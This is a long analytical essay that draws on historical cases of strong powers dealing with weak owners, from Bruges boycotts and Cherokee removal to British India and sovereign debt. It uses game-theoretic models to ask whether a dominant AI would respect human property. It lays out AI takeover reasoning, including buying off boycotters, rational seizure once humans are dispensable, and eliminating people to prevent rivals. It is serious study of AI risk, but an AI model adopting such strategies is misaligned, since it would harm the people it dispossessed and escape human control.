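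Guilds therefore needed a way to make their members obey an embargo. Many controlled valuable trading rights in their home towns and could exclude members who disobeyed. During a Genoese embargo on the Persian city of Tabriz, a Genoese merchant fell ill on the way to China and travelled home through Tabriz. His father had to justify this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted the son because he had carried no goods.

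The best evidence for the model comes from Bruges. In 1280, German merchants and most other foreign traders moved their business elsewhere because of constant abuses. They returned two years later with a new agreement, which Bruges then honoured for the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored for the Germans. The Germans' organisation in Bruges had authority only over merchants who were there, so it couldn't stop others from coming during an embargo.

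This changed when the German towns began to discipline one another. They expelled the merchants of Bremen from all their trading stations abroad because Bremen had refused to join the embargo of Norway. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans alone boycotted Bruges, and Bruges kept the agreements that followed. When they boycotted the city again in 1358, the penalty for disobedience was permanent exclusion from the Hansa, the league of German trading towns. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the boycott, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

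This history fits the model well, because the same city treated groups differently according to how well they could organise. Genoa's trade with North Africa more than doubled after a security agreement in 1161, though customs duties fell only slightly. But Greif attributes the agreement's success to a political alliance, so the growth in trade is evidence for the value of security rather than of guilds. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, use a different account of the guilds' strategies to argue that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but didn't need the internal discipline to make members obey.

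Rulers often granted foreign merchants the right to organise, which would be strange if guilds had only extracted money from rulers. Greif argues that a ruler who wants trade can gain from making it easier for others to punish him. An AI that wanted people to build more data centres might similarly welcome an organisation of owners that could boycott it, as long as it needed what they built.

Bruges's offer to Cologne shows how a strong party can break up a boycott by rewarding some of the observers. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights against a government as a coordination problem among citizens. He argues that officials respect limits on their power only if it is in their interest, and that citizens' differences make it hard for them to coordinate to enforce those limits.

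A ruler might have two groups of subjects, neither of which can stop him alone. Each group loses 1 if it resists. If he takes 3 from each group, each would accept that loss to help stop him if it expected the other to join in. If he takes 3 from the first group only, the second has no immediate reason to help, though it might do so to secure the first group's help later. But the ruler can take 3 from the first group every year and give 1 of it to the second. As long as the second group trusts him not to turn on it, it does better by staying out, and the first group can't stop him alone.

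An AI could steal on a large scale and still avoid a boycott by offering other parties something they want. It might seize data centres in one country while selling cheap medicines to another. The second country's citizens would know about the seizure and agree that it was theft, but they might keep buying if they valued the medicines more than the other country's property rights. A capable AI might also be good at working out whose help a boycott needed and how little it would take to buy them off.

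### Can reputation do without law?

Since AIs can't currently enforce contracts in court, reputation might seem a promising substitute. Filan suggests this to Salib in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview about Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Filan says that suing a company that cheats him is rarely realistic, but he can tell others about it, and companies know this. The small, repeated trades that Salib imagines between humans and AIs seem well suited to the same mechanism.

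Salib agrees that reputation matters a lot in the economy, but thinks it builds on law. Groups that manage without law tend to be small and close, and the same people make modest deals with each other repeatedly. Complex economies need commitments between strangers. Someone who pays $6,000 online for a home battery relies on the seller's ratings, but also on being able to sue if it never arrives. An AI has no such fallback under present law. If the company that owns the AI empties its digital wallet, the AI has no legal claim, because the money already belonged to the company.

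The marketplaces that Wolitzky describes partly contradict this. On eBay and Airbnb, strangers who may never meet again trade across thousands of miles, and courts get involved only in the worst cases. Reputation can therefore work on a large scale with a central record. But the company that keeps the record relies on courts to protect its own property and contracts, which supports Salib's view that law underlies such systems.

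Law helps with all four conditions when the state is stronger than the offender. Investigators find out what happened, a judge decides whether it was a breach, and the state collects the penalty whether or not the neighbours help. If the offender is an AI that no police force can overpower, a court can still investigate and give a ruling, but any penalty has to come from suppliers, customers and other governments, who must decide whether the ruling is worth acting on.

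## What has happened when strong powers dealt with weak owners?

In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on the land of the Cherokee, a Native American nation in the south-east. Nobody with an army was willing to enforce the ruling, and six years later soldiers drove the Cherokee out. In many other historical cases, a strong power dealt with owners who couldn't stop it, and no court could restrain it. Several things usually changed at once, so these cases are weaker evidence than an experiment would be, but they give some idea of whether strong powers suffered for breaking faith with weaker owners.

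### Treaties and battles in North America

The United States could acquire Native land by treaty or by force. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) compared the numbers of treaties and battles to ask why force became more common if both sides would rather settle than fight. According to a newspaper summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the army grew during the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article puts the turning point earlier, at about 1830.

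Anderson and McChesney's explanation depends on who paid for the fighting. Suppose settlers could buy a valley from its owners for $5,000 or drive them out at a cost of $20,000. Settlers who have to fight for themselves, or rely on a militia of their neighbours, will prefer to buy. If a professional army does the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere pay the $20,000, the settlers will prefer to send for the army. A standing army also creates soldiers who personally gain from war, even if the country as a whole loses.

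This theory can explain the early peace even if nobody cared about reputation. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that a war to give a few intruders their settlements would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. Buying land only because seizing it would cost more doesn't count as respecting the owners' claim to it.

The standing army is also hard to match to the change. The newspaper summary dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical article from the Independent Institute, dates it to 1865. Both dates are too late to explain a change that began around 1830. The army shrank for a decade after the Civil War, according to Legends of America's *The Army In The Indian Wars, 1865-1890*, yet the wars continued. It was still larger than it had been in 1860, however. Another possible cause is that the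 tribes of the Great Plains followed the bison and had less clearly defined land, which made buying it harder, as The American Conservative points out.

A count of treaties also leaves out their terms. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) uses the wording of about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 to rank them by harshness. Spirling found that terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. They changed little in 1871, when Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with tribes, although historians had seen that year as a possible turning point. He concludes that institutions make little difference to a weaker party that faces overwhelming power.

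By Anderson and McChesney's count, the 1820s were still peaceful, but owners may sign a treaty because they can no longer refuse. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes the years after 1812 as a buyer's market, in which officials often obtained consent through fraud and duress. Spirling's ranking is also limited, because it measures what the treaties required, not whether the government kept its promises, and because the tribes that signed in 1850 were mostly different from those that had signed in 1790.

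Other tribes did sometimes react to a breach. In the 1780s, settlers kept moving onto land that treaties had guaranteed to tribes, and the army tried and failed to evict them. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that by 1786, ten nations and confederacies had formed an alliance called the United Indian Nations. The Melians had warned Athens to expect this reaction. In 1791, a Native alliance destroyed most of an American army in the Ohio country.

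The United States responded by becoming harder to punish. Windisch's doctoral thesis (2018) argues that this defeat persuaded Americans to accept a standing army, which many had seen as a threat to liberty. The new army won in 1794, and the next year the tribes gave up most of what is now Ohio. The observers' reaction hurt the United States but protected the observers' own land for only a few years.

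### The Cherokee removal and later bargains

Assadi treats the Cherokee removal as a mistake by the stronger side. Thomas Jefferson (president 1801–1809) wanted tribes to take up intensive farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. The Cherokee took up intensive farming, but Andrew Jackson (president 1829–1837) later broke the government's treaties with them. Assadi blames Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. In his interview with Filan, Assadi adds that after that, tribes further west had good reason to reject American offers and fight to the death.

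The contrast between the two presidents is less sharp than this suggests. In 1803 Jefferson told the governor of the Indiana Territory that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then pay with land. A year earlier his administration had promised Georgia to end Native land ownership within the state. Assadi himself describes Jefferson's plan as a partly coerced sale. The harsher terms Spirling found also began before Jackson took office.

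Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their nation's government, signed a treaty giving up its land in the east. The Senate approved it by a single vote, over the protests of the Cherokee leadership. In 1838 soldiers began rounding up about 16,000 people. The usual estimate is that 4,000 of them died in the camps, on the journey west or soon afterwards.

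The United States kept making treaties with other tribes after the Cherokee removal, which suggests that the removal did not destroy their willingness to negotiate. American Indian Magazine's *1871* counts about 368 ratified treaties between 1778 and 1868, and dozens of these date from the 1850s and 1860s. The Seminoles of Florida did fight a seven-year war that cost the United States at least $30 million, but they were resisting their own removal, and they began in 1835, before soldiers had moved the Cherokee.

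The tribes may have kept signing without trusting the government, because refusing would have been worse. In that case Assadi is right that the removal damaged trust, but the damage did the United States little harm. He could cite the later western wars as part of that harm, but many of them had more immediate causes. In 1851, for example, the Santee Sioux and their neighbours in Minnesota sold about 24 million acres for a small fraction of the $1.25 an acre that the government charged settlers. The government then failed to pay as promised. In 1862, after a crop failure, the Santee Sioux tried to take the land back by force.

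Military courts sentenced 303 Santee Sioux to death after that war, and the government hanged 38. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* attributes the reprieves to fear that harshness would turn European powers against the Union in the Civil War. If so, distant observers restrained a strong power. But President Lincoln explained to the Senate that he had tried to separate men who had raped or massacred civilians from those who had fought in battles.

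On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite broken colonial treaties as a case where the stronger side could tell it was in the last round of dealing and betrayed the weaker side. They add that the European powers had no spotless reputation for diplomacy to lose, but accept that some colonisers mostly kept their agreements.

Yet reputation did matter to Americans, because their states borrowed heavily in London during the 1830s. There is little sign that the removal discouraged British lenders, but they became much more cautious in the early 1840s, after several states had defaulted. A reputation is *general* if a breach towards one party lowers trust among all others, and *partial* if only parties of the same kind react. The American reputation seems to have been partial, since investors cared about how the states treated investors.

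Sometimes nobody learned of a breach in time to react. In 1851 and 1852, more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties in secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. California's Senator Weller explained that the reservations contained gold and that the whole United States Army couldn't have kept miners out.

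The same problem weakened Jefferson's policy. A settler who seized a farm kept the whole gain, while the whole country bore any loss of trust. A government in this position may fail to protect a reputation worth protecting. An AI whose copies all share its goal would not have this problem, so it might respond more to reputation than the United States did.

### India under the British

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Bengal, where the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, made deals with local rulers. In 1757 it promised to make Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengal army, the province's ruler if he helped overthrow the current one. The Company kept its promise, but it expected more money than he could pay, and in 1760 it replaced him with his son-in-law. When the son-in-law resisted its demands, the Company fought him and put Mir Jafar back in power. By 1765 it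 controlled the province's taxes.

Historians don't dispute the basic story. It supports the claim that a strong party may drop a partner once it can manage without him. However, the Company didn't take everything. Mir Jafar's descendants lost control of Bengal but kept a title and a pension for more than a century.

Assadi points instead to the Indian princes who kept their lands throughout British rule. He notes that the rulers of Hyderabad, a large state in the south, lost theirs only in 1948, to independent India. Princes still ruled about two-fifths of the subcontinent when the British left, but they ruled on British terms. They had no independent foreign policy, and many had to pay for British-led troops. In 1853 Hyderabad had to hand over the administration of Berar, a rich cotton-growing province, because it owed money for such troops.

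The British also changed how they treated the princes. Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. He also annexed the large kingdom of Awadh, claiming that its ruler governed badly. In 1857 much of northern India rebelled. Many of the rebel soldiers came from Awadh, and some dispossessed rulers joined them. Hyderabad and several other large states sided with the British.

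The next year, Queen Victoria promised to honour the princes' treaties and take no more territory. Britain largely kept its promise to the princes for the remaining 90 years of British rule. In 1881 it even returned Mysore to its royal family after running it for 50 years.

In this case, a strong power seems to have stopped taking from weaker owners because of how other owners might respond. A prince who saw his neighbour lose a throne could side with the rebels in the next rebellion. The British also depended on the princes to govern a large area cheaply. Fear of another war could explain some of the change, but the British chose to reassure the princes rather than disarm or remove them.

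The princes lost their security once others no longer needed them. When they joined independent India, its government promised them annual payments in return for giving up their powers, and the 1950 constitution guaranteed the payments. Parliament abolished the payments in 1971, after the princes had already given up those powers. Many Indians objected to paying former royalty, so opportunism wasn't the only motive.

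Assadi also cites the Mongol conquest of northern China, where some Mongols reportedly wanted to kill the population and turn its fields into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. Assadi attributes this story to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but it comes from Chinese biographies of Yelü, which may exaggerate his role. If the story is true, the farmers survived because taxing them was worth more than using their land as pasture.

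### Tasmania

The British colonists who arrived in Tasmania in 1803 had little use for Aboriginal labour because they had convicts to work for them. During the 1820s, sheep farmers spread across the Aboriginal hunting grounds. After several years of killings on both sides, the government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi calls this the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything was clearly in the stronger side's interest.

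He attributes it to the size of the technological gap and the absence of any Tasmanian authorities the British could negotiate with. The second explanation is doubtful. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that the last groups stopped fighting because a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated an agreement with them. In 1846 survivors on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they were not prisoners but had given up their country under an agreement they still remembered. Governor Arthur, who had led the colony during the war, also came to regret that the British had not made a treaty at the start.

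The British could negotiate, but the Tasmanians couldn't make them keep their word once the fighting had stopped. Officials in London disliked the killings but were months away by ship and did little to stop them. There are still Aboriginal Tasmanians today, though people often claim they disappeared entirely. They include descendants of women who lived with seal hunters on the islands to the north.

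Assadi expects AIs to treat people better than this if the AIs develop within the same property system rather than meeting people suddenly as strangers. The Cherokee are a difficult case for this view. By 1830 they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. They had also hired lawyers to argue for them before the Supreme Court, but they still lost their land.

### Do governments repay foreign lenders to protect their reputation?

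Loans to foreign governments allow a better test, because they leave records of many borrowers, interest rates and defaults. Individual bondholders have little power over a government that refuses to pay. The political scientist Michael Tomz studied three centuries of such loans in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). He argues that investors sort governments into those that repay even in hard times, those that repay only in good times, and those that are unreliable even in good times. Investors learn a government's type by comparing its behaviour with its circumstances.

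If Tomz is right, new borrowers should pay higher interest than established ones, and the difference should shrink as they repay. Defaulting during a depression should hurt a government's reputation less than defaulting during a boom, when only the least reliable governments would default. Repaying during a depression should improve its reputation most, because governments that repay only in good times would default then. Tomz found support for these predictions in several times and places, including 18th-century Amsterdam, London in the 1820s and the years between the world wars.

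Tomz also tested whether governments repaid because they feared military force or a loss of trade. He found that lenders' home countries seldom used force simply because of a default. In the best-known example, the European blockade of Venezuela in 1902, he argues that other grievances, such as injuries to foreign citizens, were more important. Fear of losing trade doesn't seem to fully explain why Argentina's national government kept paying in the 1930s while most of Latin America defaulted. Argentina depended heavily on beef sales to Britain, but its government also paid its American lenders, who had much less power over its trade.

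The economists Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier disagree with Tomz about the role of force. They found that before 1914, creditor countries often responded to default by sending gunboats or taking control of the borrower's finances, and that this worked. Investors in the late 19th century were also mostly citizens of powerful countries, so they weren't weak in the way the Tasmanians were. Still, of these cases, Tomz's evidence on interest rates is the most direct sign that observers rewarded a strong party for keeping its word to weak ones.

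The argument from reputation applies to governments that wanted to borrow again. Like the borrowers in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment, they needed the next lender's money. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff have questioned whether even this need is enough to make a government repay if it can save the money instead.

### Does a lone superpower pay for breaking rules?

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no other state came close to matching the overall power of the United States. *World Out of Balance* (2008), by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, examined whether other states could still constrain it. Many scholars thought reputation would, because if the United States ignored international rules it disliked, others would stop trusting it to follow the rules it needed them to follow.

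Brooks and Wohlforth reply that this assumes a state has one general reputation, whereas it has several, each for a different kind of agreement. When the United States withdrew from a missile-defence treaty with Russia in 2002, for example, its trading partners learned little about whether it would keep its trade agreements, because its interests in missile defence and trade were different. Many partners also wanted access to American markets or military protection, so punishing the United States would have hurt them too. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that reputation constrained the United States much less than those scholars believed.

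Their argument relies partly on the absence of a strong reaction, which is hard to interpret because an ally may quietly look for other partners for years without any visible sign. Some allies also refused openly. In 2003 Turkey's parliament voted against letting American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. But Turkish voters opposed that war, so the vote doesn't show that Turkey was punishing the United States for breaking rules elsewhere.

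The conclusion also doesn't carry over easily to the seizure of property. The United States ignored rules and objections, but it didn't take its allies' factories or land. Even a state with a purely partial reputation would alarm its other allies by doing that. The United States also had a peer in Russia, whose nuclear weapons could have destroyed American cities.

### What went with restraint

| Case | What the strong party needed from the owners | Others who might react | Result |
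|---|---|---|---|
| Native nations in the 1790s | Peace, and neutrality in conflicts with Britain and Spain | Allied tribes and European powers | Many purchases, but also war |
| Cherokee in the 1830s | Almost nothing except land | Western tribes and sympathetic Americans | Removal |
| Indian princes after 1857 | Cheap government and loyalty | Other princes | Most kept their states until 1947 |
| Tasmanians | Almost nothing except land | Officials in London | Loss of nearly all their land |
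| Foreign bondholders | New loans | Other investors | Usually repayment, with many defaults |

Restraint was most common when the observers were in the same position as the victim and had something to withhold. Indian princes and bondholders each identified with their peers, and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe fit this pattern too. British investors in the 1830s had plenty to withhold from American states, but they had no reason to think they would be treated like the Cherokee. Many northerners petitioned Congress against Cherokee removal out of sympathy, but they were outvoted.

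The pattern comes from a handful of cases, and people chose several of them to support one side of the debate about AI. Owners whom the strong party needed were often also better able to fight, so the effects of being needed and of military strength are hard to separate.

Both sides in all these cases were also human, and far closer in ability than people and a superintelligent AI might be. Native Americans soon learned to use European guns, and Indian soldiers made up most of the army that the British used to rule India. The conquerors therefore had reasons to fear or employ the people they conquered. If an AI didn't need people's work and had nothing to fear from them, Tasmania would be a closer comparison than India.

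## Does any incentive survive when one AI has no peers?

Most of the strong powers in these historical cases had a peer. Britain had rival empires, and even the United States after 1991 had to reckon with Russia's nuclear weapons. A dominant AI has no peers, so the worst anyone can do after it seizes a holding is stop trading with it, which limits what any boycott or reputation can achieve.

### The most that others can threaten

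Suppose the AI produces *y* per period with its own machines. As before, a holding would yield *h* per period if the AI took it, and trade with people brings the AI *s*. If the AI respects the holding, it gets *y* + *s*. If it takes the holding and nobody ever deals with it again, it gets *y* + *h*. Leaving aside the one-off cost of seizure, *y* + *h* is therefore its minmax value. Since no equilibrium can pay a player less than that on average, as Fudenberg and Maskin note, none can include lasting respect for the holding unless

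*s* ≥ *h*.

Let *y* be 100, *h* be 10 and *s* be 8. Respect brings the AI *y* + *s* = 108 per period, but by seizing it can get *y* + *h* = 110 whatever anyone else does. The folk theorem can't support respect here, because it covers only payoffs above the minmax value, which is at least 110. A reputation for honesty doesn't help either, since it would bring the AI at most 108. If seizing also causes a one-time loss of *c*, the AI's guaranteed average payoff falls by (1 − δ)*c* per period, where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.99, a loss of 50 lowers that payoff only to 109.5, which is still more than 108.

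The AI would be better off seizing the holding than respecting it, even if everyone on Earth found out and refused to deal with the AI again. So it no longer matters whether victims speak up, suppliers agree on what counts as a breach, or boycotters stay united.

A peer can restore the incentive because it can do more than withhold trade. If another AI could destroy 5 of the first AI's output in every period, the first AI's guaranteed payoff would fall to 105, so an equilibrium in which it respects the holding and earns 108 would be possible again.

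A dominant AI may also respect a holding if trading with its owner is worth more to it than the holding, for example if the trade is worth 12 and the holding 8. But it can make this choice separately for each owner. It might seize the power stations, which it can run without help, and leave alone the workshops whose owners sell it something useful. The workshops' trade protects the power stations only if the workshop owners would stop selling in response to the seizure.

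Both sides of the debate about AI accept most of this. Assadi concedes that precedent has no force if only one agent matters, and Salib told Filan that his own argument excludes an AI with nothing to fear from humans. For Salib, an AI that would win a war but lose too much of value by fighting still has something to fear. He treats the value of trading with people as a separate question. For a dominant AI, only that question remains, and the answer depends on whether *s* is at least as large as *h*.

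The two sides disagree more about how likely a dominant AI is. Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster, at 5–10%. He starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks *r* is about equally likely to have been above or below 1 recently. But developers were also adding chips and data then. In an explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and the AI would have to produce its own data, so he lowers his estimate.

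That figure covers only one way for a dominant AI to emerge. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest on If Anyone Builds It that several AIs might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. Neither would require a software explosion, so the chance of a dominant AI could be well above 10% even if Assadi's estimate is right.

### People who still produce something

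Many rulers whom nobody in their territory could resist still left people with something. Olson explains this in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) with the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. The warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but Feng also used his army to suppress wandering bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

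Olson calls such a ruler a stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, so people stop producing things he could steal. A bandit who stays can collect more over time by taking only part of what people produce, because that gives them a reason to keep working. He also gains from keeping other thieves out and from building roads, since both increase the income he can tax.

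*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) turned this into a formal model, and *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) set out its equations. Let *T* be the tax rate, *G* the ruler's spending on public goods such as roads and courts, and *Y* total output. Output rises with *G* and falls with *T*, because taxes discourage work. The ruler chooses *T* and *G* to maximise what he has left, *TY* − *G*. He raises the tax rate until the loss of output from a further increase would stop revenue from growing. He spends on public goods until the last dollar adds 1/*T* dollars to output, because he receives only a share *T* of it.

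Suppose output is *Y* = 20(1 − *T*)√*G*. The table compares a stationary bandit with owners who govern themselves and tax only to pay for public goods.

| | Stationary bandit | Owners govern themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 50% | 25% |
| Spending on public goods | 6.25 | 14.06 |
| Total output | 25 | 56.25 |
| What the ruler keeps | 6.25 | 0 |
| What owners keep after tax | 12.5 | 42.19 |

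The bandit could tax output at 100%, but in this example nobody would then produce anything. Self-interest alone therefore makes him leave owners half of their output. They still keep less than a third of what they would if they governed themselves.

Azfar and McGuire's analysis implies that if a dominant AI behaved like this, people wouldn't use a government of their own to make up the difference. They show that once an autocrat has set the tax rate that suits him best, any further tax discourages work so much that taxpayers lose more than they gain from the public goods it buys. In the example, an extra local tax of 1% would leave owners about 0.25 worse off, even after counting what the revenue buys.

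The tax that a stationary bandit collects is another form of *s*, a benefit he gets only while owners keep producing. He leaves a farm with its owner if the tax brings in more than he could make by running the farm himself. Suppose an AI in the bandit's position takes a 50% tax from a farm that produces 20 per period, so it gets 10. The AI gains by seizing the farm once its own machines could make more than 10 from the land, which means they need to be only slightly more than half as productive as the farmer. The farmer could therefore lose his farm long before machines outperformed him.

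Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. But a rancher does this only because he profits from them. In the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same material into anything more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of those left are alive because some people like them. Similarly, Soares expects a capable enough AI to stop trading with people once it can use their atoms to make a better trading partner.

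Olson also observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbours, because captives produced too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding. This helped keep the neighbours free. But an AI that wants the land more than the labour has no reason to leave people on the land once they produce too little.

A dominant AI that expected to rule indefinitely might have less reason than any king to confiscate its subjects' property. Olson argues that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset whose tax yield during his expected time in power is less than its value. If an asset is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last 10 years takes it, while one who expects to last 20 leaves it alone. Many kings and dictators plundered their subjects because their time in power was limited. But, as with the data centre, a long horizon stops protecting owners once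 the AI can earn more by running the asset itself than by taxing it.

Owners also have to believe that the AI won't seize their property. Olson says that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because he can overrule any judge. He finds no long line of absolute rulers in history who continuously respected their subjects' property and contracts. If farmers expect the AI's machines to replace them in ten years, they will stop planting orchards now. Suppose this reduces the farm's output from 20 to 14. The AI then collects only 7 in tax, and it will seize the farm as soon as its machines can make more than 7.

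### Rivals and successors still to come

An AI with no peers today may have some later, and it could have reason to care how they will judge it. The people whose holdings are at stake may be the most likely to build such a peer. Soares points out that a civilisation that has just built one superintelligence could build another. He treats this as a reason for the AI to get rid of people, which he thinks would be easier than protecting everything it builds from whatever they create next.

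The danger that people will build a rival can easily outweigh the value of what they own. Suppose people hold 0.1% of all resources, and leaving them alone creates a 5% chance that they build a rival that takes 30% of what the AI has. The AI's expected loss is 1.5% of its holdings, about 15 times what it could gain by taking everything people own. The prospect of a future peer therefore restrains the AI only if the peer could appear whatever happens to people and would care how the AI had treated them.

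A commenter on Soares's post replied that the AI could watch people, since even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what a person needs to live. If so, the AI could stop people from building a rival without killing anyone. It would still have a reason to take the chip factories and large computers needed to build one, but much less reason to take houses and farms.

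A successor with different goals could be a peer that restrains the AI, which copies sharing the AI's goal cannot be. Suppose each new version of the AI is strong enough to take what the previous version owns. Taking it would gain the new version 10 now, but it would lose 30 one period later if the next version robbed it in turn. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 27 today, which is more than the gain. Each version would therefore respect its predecessor's property if it expected its successor to rob only those that had robbed others.

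There could be an equilibrium in which each version of an AI respects what its predecessors hold so that its successors will respect what it holds, but there could also be one in which every version robs the one before it. The first equilibrium protects people only if the successors count people among their predecessors, and they might instead treat the first AI as the beginning of the line. An AI that can build a successor may also be able to choose what the successor wants, in which case it doesn't need to set an example.

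### Judges the AI cannot see

A dominant AI might also wonder whether something stronger exists far away. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that it probably does. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences and agreements that dominate the cosmos. They could be advanced civilisations in distant parts of a very large universe, someone running our world as a computer simulation, or a god. They could also include superintelligences that humans have yet to build.

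A simulator could intervene in our world directly, but Bostrom explains that distant beings could influence an AI even if they could never reach it. Suppose an AI wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. A distant civilisation could make some paperclips if it predicted that the AI would behave well, and none otherwise. If the AI understood this, it would have a reason to behave well, even though neither side had sent a message.

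Bostrom suggests that members of the host might share norms, either because advanced civilisations end up with similar values or because they cooperate by predicting one another's choices. An AI could follow these norms because they are right or because it expects to benefit. He expects a superintelligence to follow them as far as is prudent, and to be much better than people at working out what they are.

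Bostrom is mainly concerned with how people and their AIs should treat the host, not with how AIs should treat people. He warns that focusing only on our own species' welfare may be unwise. He also lists several ways the norms might weigh each party's interests. If every civilisation has one vote, or older civilisations have more, people could do fairly well. If votes depend on power or energy, people might get almost nothing. So an AI could follow the cosmic norms perfectly and still take what people hold.

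Suppose, though, that the AI thinks there is a 1% chance of a hidden judge who would punish it for taking what people hold. People hold 0.1% of all resources, and the judge would make a taker lose 20%. The expected loss is 1% of 20%, or 0.2%, which is twice the gain, so the AI should leave people alone even though it is 99% sure that nobody is watching. At these stakes, any chance above 0.5% is enough to make taking a net loss on average.

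The obvious objection is that a judge with the opposite preference is just as conceivable. Critics of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the reward would be infinite, similarly point out that some other god might punish believers. Bostrom's manuscript contains a possible example, a hypothetical host consisting mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control and all ended up with the same goal. Such a host might prefer our AI to share that goal, even if pursuing it required a lot of resources, and might then regard leaving resources with people as a waste.

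If the two judges are equally likely and their penalties are the same, they cancel out and the AI takes the 0.1%. If it puts the chance of the first judge at 1% and the second at 0.6%, the net expected penalty for taking is 0.08%, which is less than the 0.1% gain, so it still takes. If it puts the chance of the second judge at 0.4%, the net penalty is 0.12% and it leaves people alone. To be deterred, the AI would need evidence that the judges differ in likelihood or severity.

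One possible reason to favour the first judge is that almost any civilisation might meet a stronger one, and so has reason to support a norm that the strong should spare the weak. Bostrom also thinks the host probably cares more about whether a new AI is cooperative than about its goals. But the norm might cover only parties that the host considers worth cooperating with. If people aren't among them, an AI could take from people without seeming uncooperative.

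Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the comments on Soares's post that people could create the judge themselves. A human civilisation that kept control of its AIs could simulate other AIs that believed they had defeated humanity, and reward those that were kind. A real AI that had just won could not rule out being in such a simulation. This is a better reason to expect the first judge than the second, because human civilisations would have an obvious interest in using resources to secure human survival. But they would have many other uses for those resources, and an AI might find ways to tell that its world was real.

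Christiano also thinks that evidential cooperation in large worlds could give an AI a very small reason to spare people. On this view, an agent should help distant agents who reason as it does, because its choice is evidence that they will help it in return. Soares said this had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. He found it plausible that an AI would record people's brains to sell to aliens, since he expects evolved aliens to have more in common with us than a machine-trained AI would. But an AI could sell the recordings and still take everything those people owned.

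We have no evidence about any of these judges that could settle the matter. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a reply to Bostrom, breaks his argument into a sequence of assumptions and examines each one. A summary of the reply raises the question of whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. It concludes that the argument needs better support for its assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike.

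A superintelligent AI might know more than we do about whether anything is judging its conduct, which could weaken the incentive. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following the norms may depend on kinds of uncertainty that later knowledge removes. If an AI leaves people alone only because it can't rule out a judge, people lose that protection once it can rule one out.

### Does it matter that sparing people is cheap?

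The share of resources that people need could eventually be tiny, but Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that this alone wouldn't give an AI a reason to leave it to them. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up only about 0.000000045% of the energy it could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

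Christiano accepts that the AI needs some reason, but argues that even a very weak one would be enough. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on causes that most of them barely care about, such as helping strangers or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks it would be hard to be confident that an AI had no such preference at all. This is mostly an argument about the AI's values, but it applies equally to weak incentives such as fear of a hidden judge.

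Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that was completely indifferent to people. He believes that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as fully solving the problem of giving it good values. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, rather than 99%. Another commenter first put the chance that it would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then lowered it to about 20%, partly because of possible trade with distant parties. These are guesses about events nobody has observed, but they show that people who take the danger seriously disagree about how much a small incentive could do.

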